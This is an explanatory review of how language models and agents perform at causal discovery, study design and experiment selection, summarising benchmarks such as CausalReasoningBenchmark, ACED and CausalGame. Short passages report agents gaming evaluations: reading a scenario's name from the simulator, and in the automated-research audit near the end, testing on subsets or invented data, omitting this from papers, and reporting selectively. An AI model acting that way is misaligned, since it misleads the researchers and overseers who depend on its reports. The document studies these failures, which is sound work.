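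*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) resolves disagreements between the language model's graph and the statistical graph with a weighted sum of two statistical scores and one score from the language model. Strong data can therefore override the variable names. For the Gaussian pair, the statistical scores are the same in both directions, so the names determine the direction. This is reasonable if the user knows it, but a finished graph seldom shows it. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that an arrow in such a combined graph may reflect the dataset, the training text, the wording of the prompt or a hallucination, and a reader cannot tell which.

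Li and Russo's algorithm uses a language model's answers only to set the direction of links that the data support, and only if the model gives the same answer five times out of five. Even with these restrictions, they found that when the answers were poor and the statistical evidence was good, adding the answers lowered F1 by 0.12 on average. The algorithm treats the model's directions as fixed and resolves contradictions by discarding test results, so a wrong direction can make it discard correct ones. The loss almost disappeared when the model received variable names without descriptions, falling to 0.013 in the worst group. Fuller descriptions usually improved the model's answers, but they could also mislead it.

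The language model in that study never saw the data, so the conflict arose inside the algorithm. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, come closer to testing whether models follow the information they are given. They told more than 20 models that two causes produce one effect, using either familiar names or random strings for the variables, and asked for probabilities. Most models followed the stated rule more strictly than people did, and step-by-step reasoning made many of them more consistent. The models also made less allowance than people for unmentioned causes, which is worrying where hidden confounders are likely. But the prompts stated the causal structure and included no data that contradicted it.

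A sharper test would use a table whose data determine the causal direction, such as the earlier linear example with uniform noise, and ask the model to name the cause before and after the two column headings are swapped. The correct answer changes with the swap, because the same column of numbers is still the cause but now has the other name. If the model gives the same name both times, it has answered from the names.

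## Language models that design observational studies

Scientists often want to know the size of an effect, not only see a graph. They can give a language model a question, a data file and a description of the columns, and leave it to plan the study and compute the answer. This involves identification and estimation. Identification means choosing a comparison that would reveal the effect if the data were unlimited. Estimation means computing the effect, and its uncertainty, from the data available. In the kidney stone example, choosing to compare patients within each stone size was identification, and calculating the weighted success rates was estimation.

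CausalPFN assumes from the start that the measured variables account for all confounding, which is how it identifies causal effects. Social scientists often find that assumption implausible, so they look for quasi-experiments, in which something close to chance decided who got the treatment. Three quasi-experimental designs are common.

- An instrumental variable, such as the random clinic invitations in the CausalFM example, affects the outcome only through the treatment.
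- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won and narrowly lost, because luck largely decides which side they fall on.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that got the treatment with the change in a group that did not. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### The right type of design with the wrong details

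Ayush Sawarni, Jiyuan Tan and Vasilis Syrgkanis at Stanford built CausalReasoningBenchmark (2026) to score identification and estimation separately. It has 174 questions about 139 real datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. They asked GPT-5.3, which could inspect each file and run Python code, to specify a complete design and then give an estimate with a standard error.

| Part of the design | Correct |
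|---|---|
| Type of design | 81.0% |
| Exact quantity to estimate | 74.7% |
| Treatment | 87.4% |
| Outcome | 96.0% |
| Control variables | 70.7% |
| Details specific to the design, such as the instrument or cutoff | 90.8% |
| All of these | 37.9% |

A design has many parts, so modest error rates add up. If the errors in the first six rows were independent, only about a third of the designs would be entirely right.

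The results also differed by type of design. (The table leaves out the single question about a randomized trial, which the model got right.)

| Design in the answer key | Questions | Whole design right | Right type | Median error in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 36% | 86% | 50% |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | 40 | 30% | 40% | 4% |
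| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 11% | 95% | 21% |

The score of 38% probably understates how well the model did. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the quantity a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key called it a "conditional average treatment effect". Strictly, the first term refers to the average effect among people whose treatment is changed by an instrument, but many economists also use it for the effect at a cutoff.

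Another 24 errors come from the IHDP data on premature babies. GPT-5.3 classified these data as coming from a randomized trial and listed no controls. Sawarni and his co-authors suspect that the word "assignment" in the question caused the mistake. But IHDP was a randomized trial before its treated group was altered for the benchmark, so the model's answer may have come from training data about the original study. On the other 150 questions, the model identified the right type of design 94% of the time. Counting both groups of errors as correct would raise the score for whole designs to 68% at most.

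Scores for these study designs depend heavily on how strictly graders read the answers. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) had nine models commit to designs for published economics studies before seeing any data. At first, 12% of the designs had no critical mismatch with the reference. The share rose to 75% after a review removed mismatches over choices that the models' briefing had left open.

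Some of GPT-5.3's other errors are harder to excuse. One question is whether growing up with sisters changes men's views on gender roles, and the treatment is the share of a man's siblings who are girls. Parents who want a particular mix of sons and daughters may keep having children until they get it, so this share can reflect the parents' own views. The published study therefore used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument and adjusted for the number of siblings. GPT-5.3 picked the right treatment and outcome, but it relied on adjusting for measured variables and named no instrument, although the data file had a column for the one the study used.

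The most common fault, found in 42 cases, was leaving out controls that the reference design required. For example, GPT-5.3 listed no controls for the questions on whether gender quotas in parliament change public health spending. The reference design adjusts for five country characteristics, measured in an earlier period.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

In ten cases, GPT-5.3 made the opposite mistake and adjusted for a variable it should not have adjusted for, such as a consequence of the treatment. An example based on the quota study, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose a quota raises women's share of seats by 10 percentage points, and each extra point raises health spending by $1 per person, so the quota raises spending by $10 per person. Suppose also that an egalitarian electorate adds 10 points to women's share without any quota, and raises health spending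 by a further $10 per person for other reasons.

An analyst who adjusts for women's share of seats compares countries where that share is the same. Suppose the share is 10 points above the baseline in two countries. The one with a quota and an ordinary electorate spends $10 more than the baseline, while the one with no quota and an egalitarian electorate spends $20 more. The quota therefore appears to cut spending by $10, although it actually raises spending by $10. Women's share of seats is a collider because the quota and the electorate both affect it. Adding more countries would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer, and nothing in the regression output would look unusual.

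### Good estimates from faulty designs

GPT-5.3's estimates matched the reference more closely than its designs did. The median error was 13.5%, and only two of the 174 estimates had the wrong sign, while 83% fell inside the reference study's confidence interval. The evaluation software can adjust for mismatched units by multiplying an estimate by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, whichever brings it closest to the reference, but this would also mask a genuine tenfold error.

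These results suggest that many of the faults in the designs made little difference to the answer. In the group of questions that includes IHDP, the median error was only 4%, even though the model misread most of the designs. But in about a fifth of all questions, the model's result and the reference differed on whether the effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and a paper's main conclusion often depends on that.

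Agreement with a published design is also an imperfect standard. In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed 70 instrumental variable designs from three leading journals. Based on the published figures, 10% of the effects were not statistically significant, but the share was between 17% and 35% with methods better suited to such designs. In 68 of the 70 designs, the estimated effect was larger with the instrument than with ordinary regression, and in 24 it was at least five times as large. This pattern is suspicious because researchers usually use an instrument when they expect ordinary regression to exaggerate the effect.

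Lal and colleagues mainly blame weak instruments combined with violated assumptions. The estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the treatment, so a weak instrument magnifies any error. Suppose an instrument violates the assumptions by directly raising the outcome by 0.02. If it raises the share of people treated by 50 percentage points, the estimate is off by 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. If it raises that share by only 5 points, the error is 0.4.

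Published regression discontinuity results have problems as well. In *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021) found that estimates in top political science journals bunch just above the threshold for significance, and they worry that many effects are exaggerated. A model's design may therefore be better than the published design it departs from. Even in the sibling study, a younger sister might influence a boy in ways the overall share of sisters doesn't capture.

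The source papers and textbook datasets may also be in GPT-5.3's training data, in which case its scores would overstate how well it handles new problems. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) found that GPT-5-mini's score for choosing a method averaged 54 out of 100 on real studies but 82 on textbook examples. They attribute the gap to messier data and more complex designs. Recall alone cannot explain the gap, because the model also scored 82 on newly simulated problems. Models often defaulted to ordinary regression when the study needed a different method.

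### Newer models and questions without an answer

Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.3. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on invented stories with simulated data, so the models could not answer by recalling a published study. Some effects were not identifiable, and for those the right response was to decline to answer.

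All twelve models read the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed much more in judging what could be inferred from it. GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, scoring 96% on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90% on a harder one. The models' most common reasoning error was claiming that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable, usually because the story contained an instrumental variable.

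One of the stories shows how using an instrument can lead to a wrong conclusion. A subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unmeasured soil property affects both irrigation and erosion. An analyst can use the subsidy to estimate how irrigation affects erosion on the farms that irrigate because of the subsidy. Estimating the average effect over all farms requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every farm.

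The models' uncertainty estimates were even weaker. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was well centred but too narrow. CausalPFN's intervals had a similar problem in the breast cancer scenario.

Models can also fail at carrying out a design. In CausalVerify, 15.5% of the analyses that ran without error on simulated data still failed the check, even though an estimate could be 50% off and pass. Zhang and colleagues then gave the nine models a reference design and its technical conventions, such as the form of the standard error. The share of runs that recovered both the estimate and its standard error rose from 15.0% to 51.5%. In many of the remaining runs, the code never executed, sometimes because the model had reached its output limit. Claude models had helped build the reference designs, and the two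 Claude models in the test improved most, but the other seven also improved, from 9.3% to 39.4%.

### Leaving the design to people

Some developers try to automate the whole choice of method. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that follows a decision tree to select a method and then checks the method's assumptions against the data. By contrast, *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) presents oci-agent, developed by a team at Netflix, in which a person writes the analysis plan and the language model carries it out with tested procedures.

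1. The person names the treatment, the outcome and the confounders, and the periods over which to measure them.
2. The model fills in a prepared notebook, which runs established statistical software. For a yes-or-no treatment, it applies the same doubly robust formula that Melnychuk and colleagues used to correct CausalPFN.
3. The notebook checks whether the treated and untreated groups are similar after weighting, and whether each subject's estimated probability of treatment lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If too many fall outside that range, the model drops them and must warn that the result applies only to the remaining subjects.
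4. The model then acts as a critic, reviewing the output and listing its weaknesses. The person decides whether the assumptions are plausible and the estimate is fit to use.

Chou and colleagues ran the notebook on 231 datasets from the ACIC 2016 benchmark. Its error for the average effect on the treated was low compared with those of the 44 methods in the original competition, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. This accuracy comes mostly from the statistical software, while the language model's contribution was to grade the estimates. For the average effect over everyone, which is harder to estimate in these data, the model passed 192 estimates and rejected 39, and those it passed had smaller errors and better coverage. Chou and colleagues did not compare the model's grading with a fixed rule that rejects any estimate that fails the checks, so the model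 may not have been needed even for grading.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same plan with different amounts of help on ten of the datasets. With only a prompt and a small sample of the data, its answers were unrelated to the true effects. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten. The prompt-only version was very easy to beat because it could not run any code. It is more telling that the workflow also beat versions in which the model wrote its own code, including one with instructions to use a suitable modern method.

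The hardest test used the real earnings data behind the Lalonde benchmarks. Training raised annual earnings by an estimated $1,794 in the trial, but Chou and colleagues supplied data only on the trainees and on survey respondents who were much better off, so a raw comparison made training appear to lower earnings.

| Comparison group | Raw difference in earnings | oci-agent's median error |
|---|---|---|
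| CPS | −$8,498 | 19% (about $340) |
| PSID | −$15,205 | 52% (about $930) |

Because a model could have memorized the well-known answer of $1,794, the researchers renamed the columns, resampled the rows and shifted the treated group's earnings by known amounts. If the model were repeating the old answer, its estimates would not have moved with the shift. In a version without the workflow, they moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of shift, so the model was mostly using the data. When it wrote its own code, its error was often larger than the effect, so an answer of zero would have been closer. The critic withheld certification from 19 of the 20 PSID estimates because the groups were too different. This was appropriate, since an error of 52% is too large for most purposes.

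None of these tests measures whether the right confounders were chosen. The workflow avoids the most common fault in GPT-5.3's designs by having a person choose them in the plan. Its checks also cover only measured variables, so they would miss a hidden confounder.

In one internal Netflix study, the workflow's estimate was a quarter of the one the same model produced alone with a linear regression. The true effect is unknown, but the smaller estimate is plausible because early users of a new feature differ from other subscribers. The workflow also dropped many subscribers, however, so some of the gap may come from studying a different group.

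### Auditing the assumptions

A language model might instead review a design people have already chosen. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, which searches a difference-in-differences paper for evidence on eleven points, such as whether the groups followed similar trends before the policy. It rates the risk on each point as low, medium or high, and gives no rating if it finds no relevant evidence.

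ARGUS, running on GPT-4o, caught eight of eleven flaws planted one at a time in a short invented study of environmental policy. A keyword search caught two. On 26 real economics papers, ARGUS gave no rating for about 40% of the points. Two human annotators also rated five of these papers, and ARGUS rated 33 of the 55 points in those five. Of its 33 ratings, 25 were more severe than the annotators' and none was more lenient.

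Most of the excess severity arose because ARGUS, when it found only a loosely related passage, usually treated the evidence as missing from the paper and rated the risk as high. Changing those ratings to medium raised the number of points on which ARGUS agreed with the annotators from 8 to 25, but a program that always answered "medium" would have agreed on 26. ARGUS may still be useful for pointing a reviewer to passages worth checking. Its value for climate policy is unknown, because none of the real papers in the test evaluated a climate policy.

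## Language-model agents that choose their own experiments

An experiment can settle causal questions that observational data leave open. In the two-variable Gaussian example, one batch of 400 measurements with X set to 1 would be enough to tell whether X causes Y. The mean of Y would be 0.8 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the batch would estimate that mean to within about 0.1.

Choosing the experiment is then the hard part. A system with 25 adjustable settings has 300 pairs of settings, each with many possible doses, but a laboratory may be able to run only a few tests.

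### A greenhouse with falling yields

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to repair simulated production systems whose output had dropped. In one system, a greenhouse, the agent receives a report listing about 25 controls, such as irrigation frequency, and 26 signals it can measure. It may run up to 15 experiments. In each, it either measures 400 units as they currently run, or sets any combination of controls and measures a fresh batch of 400. It can also analyze the results in Python.

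The fault in this greenhouse is the irrigation, which runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem that leads to leaf damage. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield above a certain dose. Soil moisture correlates with yield, but only because a hidden difference between planting cohorts affects both. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

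The variable names and units are realistic, but the program assigns the causal roles at random, so irrigation may have no effect in the next greenhouse. The agent therefore can't rely on what the names suggest and has to experiment.

At the end, the agent recommends a fix, and the benchmark simulates it and measures its effect on the system's true objective. The agent never sees this objective, which can differ from the reported output. A fix works if it achieves at least 90% of the best known fix's improvement, which in the greenhouse is about 315 of the possible 350 grams. The fix rate is the share of systems for which the agent recommends a working fix. Acceptance also requires a largely correct causal account. The agent must name a signal that tracks the hidden cause, list the misleading correlates and say which way each effective control works.

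### Repairing a system and answering a question

The next table gives results for 54 systems, averaged over three runs for the first three models. The last column gives results on a separate set of 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one named variable affects another. The agents could again request data. The ranges cover three ways of organizing the agent.

| Model | Fix rate | Acceptance | Questions answered correctly |
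|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% | 62–94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32% | 66–92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 17% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 2% | 96–100% |

Every open-weight model also had an acceptance rate below 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently collect and interpret causal evidence when someone had already posed the question, yet it almost never repaired a system. The two tasks are not fully comparable, because the systems behind the questions have no hidden variables, which makes their data easier to interpret. But easier data alone would not explain why the ranking of the models nearly reverses between the two tasks.

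### Where the investigations stopped

The benchmark can grade any combination of settings, so Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues could also check every experiment run during an investigation. These figures are percentages of investigations in each model's first run.

| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested an effective control on its own | 94 | 91 | 59 | 57 | 55 |
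| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89 | 87 | 44 | 54 | 49 |
| Ran a working fix | 50 | 44 | 39 | 6 | 20 |
| Recommended a working fix | 50 | 50 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Also explained it correctly | 41 | 43 | 17 | 2 | 11 |

Most open-weight models changed an effective control by itself in half of their investigations or fewer. An agent that changes several controls at once can't tell which of them made the difference. The GPT-6 models rarely had this problem. They failed most often because they had the wrong dose or had missed a second control. Agents had less trouble recognizing success, and those that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

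Some agents also lost track of what they had found. On each turn, the agent sees only its latest result and its own notes, though it can reload earlier data with code. When the researchers supplied the full conversation instead, acceptance rose from 41% to 56% for GPT-6 Astra and from 4% to 19% for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Claude Opus 5.5 found more working fixes but explained hardly any more of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. These results come from single runs, which vary a lot. In three identical trials on the same 54 systems, Sol's acceptance was 43%, 22% and 31%.

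### Two causes, or two kinds of patient

The systems come in nine types, each with its own trap. The three leading models did fairly well on some types. For example, all three fixed more than 70% of the systems in which a control improves the reported output but not the true objective.

Every model did very poorly on two types of problem. In the first, two independent causes each account for part of the loss. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 2% of these, GPT-6 Astra 6% (one of 18 attempts) and GPT-6.1 Sol none. Agents rarely recommended remedies for both causes, perhaps because they took the first improvement as a sign that they had found the answer. If each cause accounts for half the loss, fixing only one recovers 50% of the possible benefit.

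In the second type, a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another. If it adds 10 units of output in half the batch and removes 10 in the other half, the average effect is zero and the treatment looks useless. The agent has to split the batch by a measured marker, treat only the subgroup that benefits, and also repair a second cause. The fix rates were 0%, 6% and 0%. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the right subgroup policy in three cases but left out the other repair each time. This gap is worrying for medicine, where treatments often affect patients differently.

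### A short script does almost as well

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues compared the agents with a scripted procedure that was also limited to 15 experiments. The script measures one batch, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of the one or two that work best. On the subset of 54 systems, the script fixed 51% and GPT-6 Astra fixed 53%. On the full set of 540, the script fixed 53% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

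The designers built the systems so that a fix chosen from correlations alone would usually fail. The script succeeded because it used correlations only to decide what to test. It fixed none of the systems with two causes or opposing subgroups, so it must have fixed about two thirds of the rest. But it explained the mechanism poorly, and it had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. GPT-6 Astra's fix rate was 65% when it had the full conversation available.

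### Choosing the most informative experiment

Statisticians have a more principled way to choose. They list the candidate causal models with their probabilities and, for each possible experiment, calculate

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the result

If the three Gaussian models (X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden Z causes both) are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Setting X changes Y only in the first model. The experiment therefore identifies that model with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 it leaves two equally likely models, or 1 bit of entropy. The expected remaining entropy is 0.67 bits, so the experiment gains 0.92 bits on average. If Y does not change, setting Y and observing X gains the last bit, so two experiments are always enough.

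The program that Roy and Parbhoo built for the Corr2Cause puzzles chooses its interventions this way, but it only prompts a language model for their results, and it treats each reply as 90% likely to be right. For the Gaussian pair, the reply could only be a guess, yet each "yes" would multiply the odds in favour of "X causes Y" by nine. The program could therefore assign a very high probability to an answer without gaining any information about the system.

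The paper's guarantee of fast convergence is also too strong. By its formula, if the model's answers were 99.9% reliable, one yes-or-no question would almost always be enough to pick the right graph out of eight, but doing so takes three questions even when the answers are perfect.

A scientist may also not need information about the whole graph. For the yes-or-no questions in *ACED*, one classical program first learned the graph's equivalence class, then chose interventions to determine the direction of the remaining arrows. Another used its queries on the relation named in the question. With 500 rows per query, the first program answered 82% of the questions correctly and the second 97%.

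*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports an encouraging result from combining a language model, which helps propose candidate laws, with a numerical search that picks the experiments. The system passed 75% to 78% of its tests on simulated worlds, compared with 16% for an existing language-model agent. The gap can't all be due to better experiments, because the two systems differ in other ways and the existing agent often failed to submit a valid law.

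### Seeing only the survivors

An agent in ACED gets results from 400 units at a time. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much poorer evidence. The agents design a drone by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven components. They can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, and they see damage only on the drones that return. Then 1,000 drones fly with the final design. Some of the 14 scenarios add measurement noise or a hidden confounder.

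In some scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather destroys some antennas, and those drones are more likely to survive. Returning drones therefore often have broken antennas. A designer who sees this may want to strengthen the antenna, but that would make drones less likely to survive. This is selection on a collider, as in the British COVID-19 testing.

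The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Leaving the initial design unchanged gives 49%. When the researchers removed the selection bias, the agents' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the bias explains much of the shortfall. All the models are older than GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform.

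The agents also had to explain their designs in reports, which language models graded. The graders gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. They agreed only moderately on this part, but even on a generous reading, most of the successful designs lacked a correct explanation. In early runs, some agents took a shortcut by reading the scenario's name from the simulator. This raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected trials, until the researchers removed the name.

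In about 10% of the antenna sessions, an agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a strong one. ACED's agents seldom abandoned a working fix, and batch size may explain the difference. In a batch of 20 drones, a design with a true survival rate of 70% will typically show a rate between 50% and 90%, so a good design can easily look worse than a bad one. The remedy is to test promising designs again. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) found that when measurements are noisy, agents divide them badly between new conditions and repeats.

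### Do agents use the results?

An agent could choose sensible experiments and still ignore the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with recorded data from experiments that switched off genes. In each of five rounds, an agent picked 128 genes and learned which were "hits", meaning that switching them off changed the cell in the desired way. A second version of the agent received the same results shuffled among the genes. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 hits with the true results and 54 with the shuffled ones.

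The ACED paper cites this as a finding about language-model agents in general, but the shuffling test covered only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. The study also includes Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, but without shuffled results.

Newer models do respond to experimental results. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a different set of gene experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.3 hits with true results, 18.4 with shuffled ones and 20.4 with none. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, gained almost nothing from true results, partly because nearly half of the genes it proposed were not in the library. The prompt also listed the most common name prefixes among the hits, which made related genes easier to find. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that hiding the results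 lowered the score of every language model tested on a similar task. A program trained specifically for that task did better than the language models. In *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026), a language model tuned the training of neural networks, and swapping the scores of earlier trials changed its next proposal every time.

Agents may change their proposals after new results without improving them. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated what five leading models believed after each batch of results on seven chemical and biological datasets. An agent that reasons well should not be able to predict which way the next result will shift its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have adjusted them. The models failed this test by overreacting to new data. They also kept proposing candidates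 close to those already tried, even though 92% of their reasoning texts mentioned exploring. No version reliably beat standard statistical methods.

Removing the record of earlier results made the models explore again, whereas in ACED a fuller record helped some of them. This is probably because repairing a system requires combining evidence from several tests, while searching a large library requires moving beyond the part already explored.

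### How much the simulations resemble a laboratory

Because ACED assigns causal roles at random, recall can't explain a good score, but agents also can't benefit from the prior knowledge that helps real scientists. Without seeing any results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found almost twice as many gene hits as random choice would (20.4 against 11.0). A laboratory agent could use such knowledge to narrow 25 controls to a handful, so ACED may understate how well agents would do in a well-studied field. It may especially penalize models that rely on what they know about greenhouses. Running the same repairs with meaningless labels would test whether the names mislead these models.

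In other respects the simulated systems are easier than a laboratory. The agent receives a list that is certain to include the right controls, whereas a chemist may have to think of the relevant variable before anyone can test it. The agent's settings also take effect exactly, and the signals have no measurement error or drift. Even the gene studies used recorded results, so an agent that repeated a test would have got the same answer.

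The 43% acceptance rate therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would succeed in a real laboratory. The steps at which agents failed are more likely to be the same there, because a real system can also have two causes, or a treatment that harms some recipients. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest building systems in which knowledge of the field narrows the search without revealing the answer.

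## When AI agents are given the whole research task

A scientist can also hand an agent the whole project, from drawing the causal graph to writing the paper. Each step then builds on the one before it, possibly without anyone looking at the results in between.

### A wrong arrow, followed to publication

Suppose an agent receives the records of 1,000 patients with an infection, showing each patient's steroid dose, white-cell count and days in hospital. The records don't show how severe the infection was. Severe infections raise the white-cell count and lengthen the stay, and steroids also raise the count. In this invented example, steroids have no effect on the stay, and doctors chose the doses without regard to severity:

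count = dose + severity + noise

stay = severity + noise

Each quantity is a deviation from its average. The dose, the severity and the two noise terms are independent, with variance 1.

1. The agent draws an arrow from the count to the dose, because doctors often look at the white-cell count before they prescribe. In these records, the laboratory measured the count after treatment, so the arrow should run the other way.
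2. The wrong arrow makes the count look like a confounder, so the agent adjusts for it. The count is really a collider, a common effect of dose and severity.
3. The agent fits stay = a × dose + b × count. The dose has no covariance with the stay, which requires a + b = 0. The count has a covariance of 1 with the stay, which requires a + 3b = 1. So a = −0.5, and each unit of steroid appears to shorten the stay by half a day, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.59.
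4. The agent chooses a randomized trial as its next experiment, with 1,000 new patients and the same spread of doses, and analyzes it with the same regression. The doses in the records were already unrelated to severity, so the trial data follow the same equations, and a is again about −0.5.
5. The agent writes that steroids shorten hospital stays and that a randomized trial has confirmed it.

The false effect appears because, among patients with the same count, infection contributes less to the count of those on a higher dose, so they are less ill. In ten of its 174 study designs, GPT-5.3 adjusted for a variable that it should not have adjusted for.

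The agent had two chances to notice the mistake. The first was in the records, where dose and stay are uncorrelated. But an agent that trusts its graph can attribute this to confounding that hides the benefit, as confounding did hide the effect of chemotherapy in the breast cancer data. The trial was a better chance, but the agent used its graph to analyze the results. Comparing stays by dose without adjustment would have given an effect of about 0, with a margin of 0.09 days either way, and could have led the agent to correct the graph.

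### The cost in false findings

An agent can test hundreds of effects with little effort, so a small fault in its method can produce many false findings. Suppose it tests 100 effects, ten of them real, and reports a finding whenever the effect's 95% interval excludes zero. With 80% power, it detects eight of the real ones.

| Coverage of the intervals | Real effects reported | False effects reported | Share of findings that are false |
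|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as stated | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 54% | 8 | 41.4 | 84% |

With accurate intervals, 4 or 5 of the 12 or 13 findings are false. With 54% coverage, about 41 of 49 are.

The 54% is CausalPFN's coverage in the pancreatitis scenario with 1,000 patients. The true effect there was not zero, but the illustration assumes the same coverage when the true effect is zero. Coverage could then be much better if CausalPFN shrinks its estimates towards "no effect", or worse if it fails to remove strong confounding. The result also depends on how many of the tested effects are real. If half were real, with the same power, 6% of the reported effects would be false with accurate intervals and 37% with 54% coverage. Agents that test every pair of columns in a table will probably test a much lower share of real effects than a scientist who tests only favoured hypotheses.

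### Four pitfalls of automated research

Most audits of research agents cover prediction, machine learning or computational science, not causal inference. But they measure how agents choose tests, handle data and report results, which agents also do in causal projects.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two systems that run machine-learning projects from the idea to the finished paper. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. The systems had to work out the hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers set up a separate experiment for each of four pitfalls.

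| Pitfall | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Pick four of 20 datasets, with the best previous score shown for each | Took the first four on the list in 82% of selections | Took 47% from the easiest group, against 18% with the scores hidden |
| Leaking test data | Flip 20% or 30% of the labels, so that honest scores should stay near 80% or 70% at most | One of 20 runs went slightly over | Four of 20 runs reported 97% to 100% |
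| Misusing metrics | Offer two equally valid measures, with noise that lowers one of them | Choice depended on which came first in the prompt | Reported both in 55% of runs and neither in 40% |
| Reporting selectively | Reverse the test scores of five candidate studies, leaving their training and validation scores alone | Picked the best-validated study 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5% | Picked it 31.5% of the time, down from 82% |

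Neither system looked at the test labels or seemed to pick a metric because it made its results look better. The impossible scores arose because The AI Scientist v2 tested on a subset of the data or on data it made up, and its papers sometimes left this out.

Selective reporting is the most serious of these results. Both systems decide which experiment to develop or report using a scoring step that receives the test scores. The models were weak by the standards of late 2026, but a stronger model in the same pipeline would also be given the test scores.

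An agent doing causal inference could make the equivalent mistake by trying several sets of control variables and reporting whichever gives an effect. If it ran five independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In the illustration above, 90 such effects would produce about 20 false findings instead of 4 or 5. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the actual increase would be smaller.

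Reviewers who read only the paper are unlikely to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues built a set of 200 projects for each pitfall, half of them flawed, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the flawed ones. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74% when it also received the logs and code. For leaked data, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, which may have made them easier to find. Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Still, only the logs would show a reader which analyses an agent ran but left out of the paper.

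### When a mistake raises the score

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, describes an October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions contained at least one methodological error, whichever model produced them. Solutions with leakage, where a model uses information it would not have in real use, tended to report higher accuracy. Choosing the agent with the best score may therefore mean choosing one whose solution has leakage.

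*LeakBench* (2026) shows how agents leak later information into predictions from hospital data. A model that predicts a patient's outcome at admission can use only what the hospital knows then, but the agents also selected later laboratory results, length of stay and procedures. The agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed the audit. One small local language model wrote code with a precision-recall score of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the leaked information.

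This is the same timing error as in the steroid example, where the agent treated a measurement taken after treatment as if it had been taken before. A prediction model with this error fails on new patients, so the error eventually shows, but a biased causal estimate can persist because each new dataset of the same kind repeats the bias.

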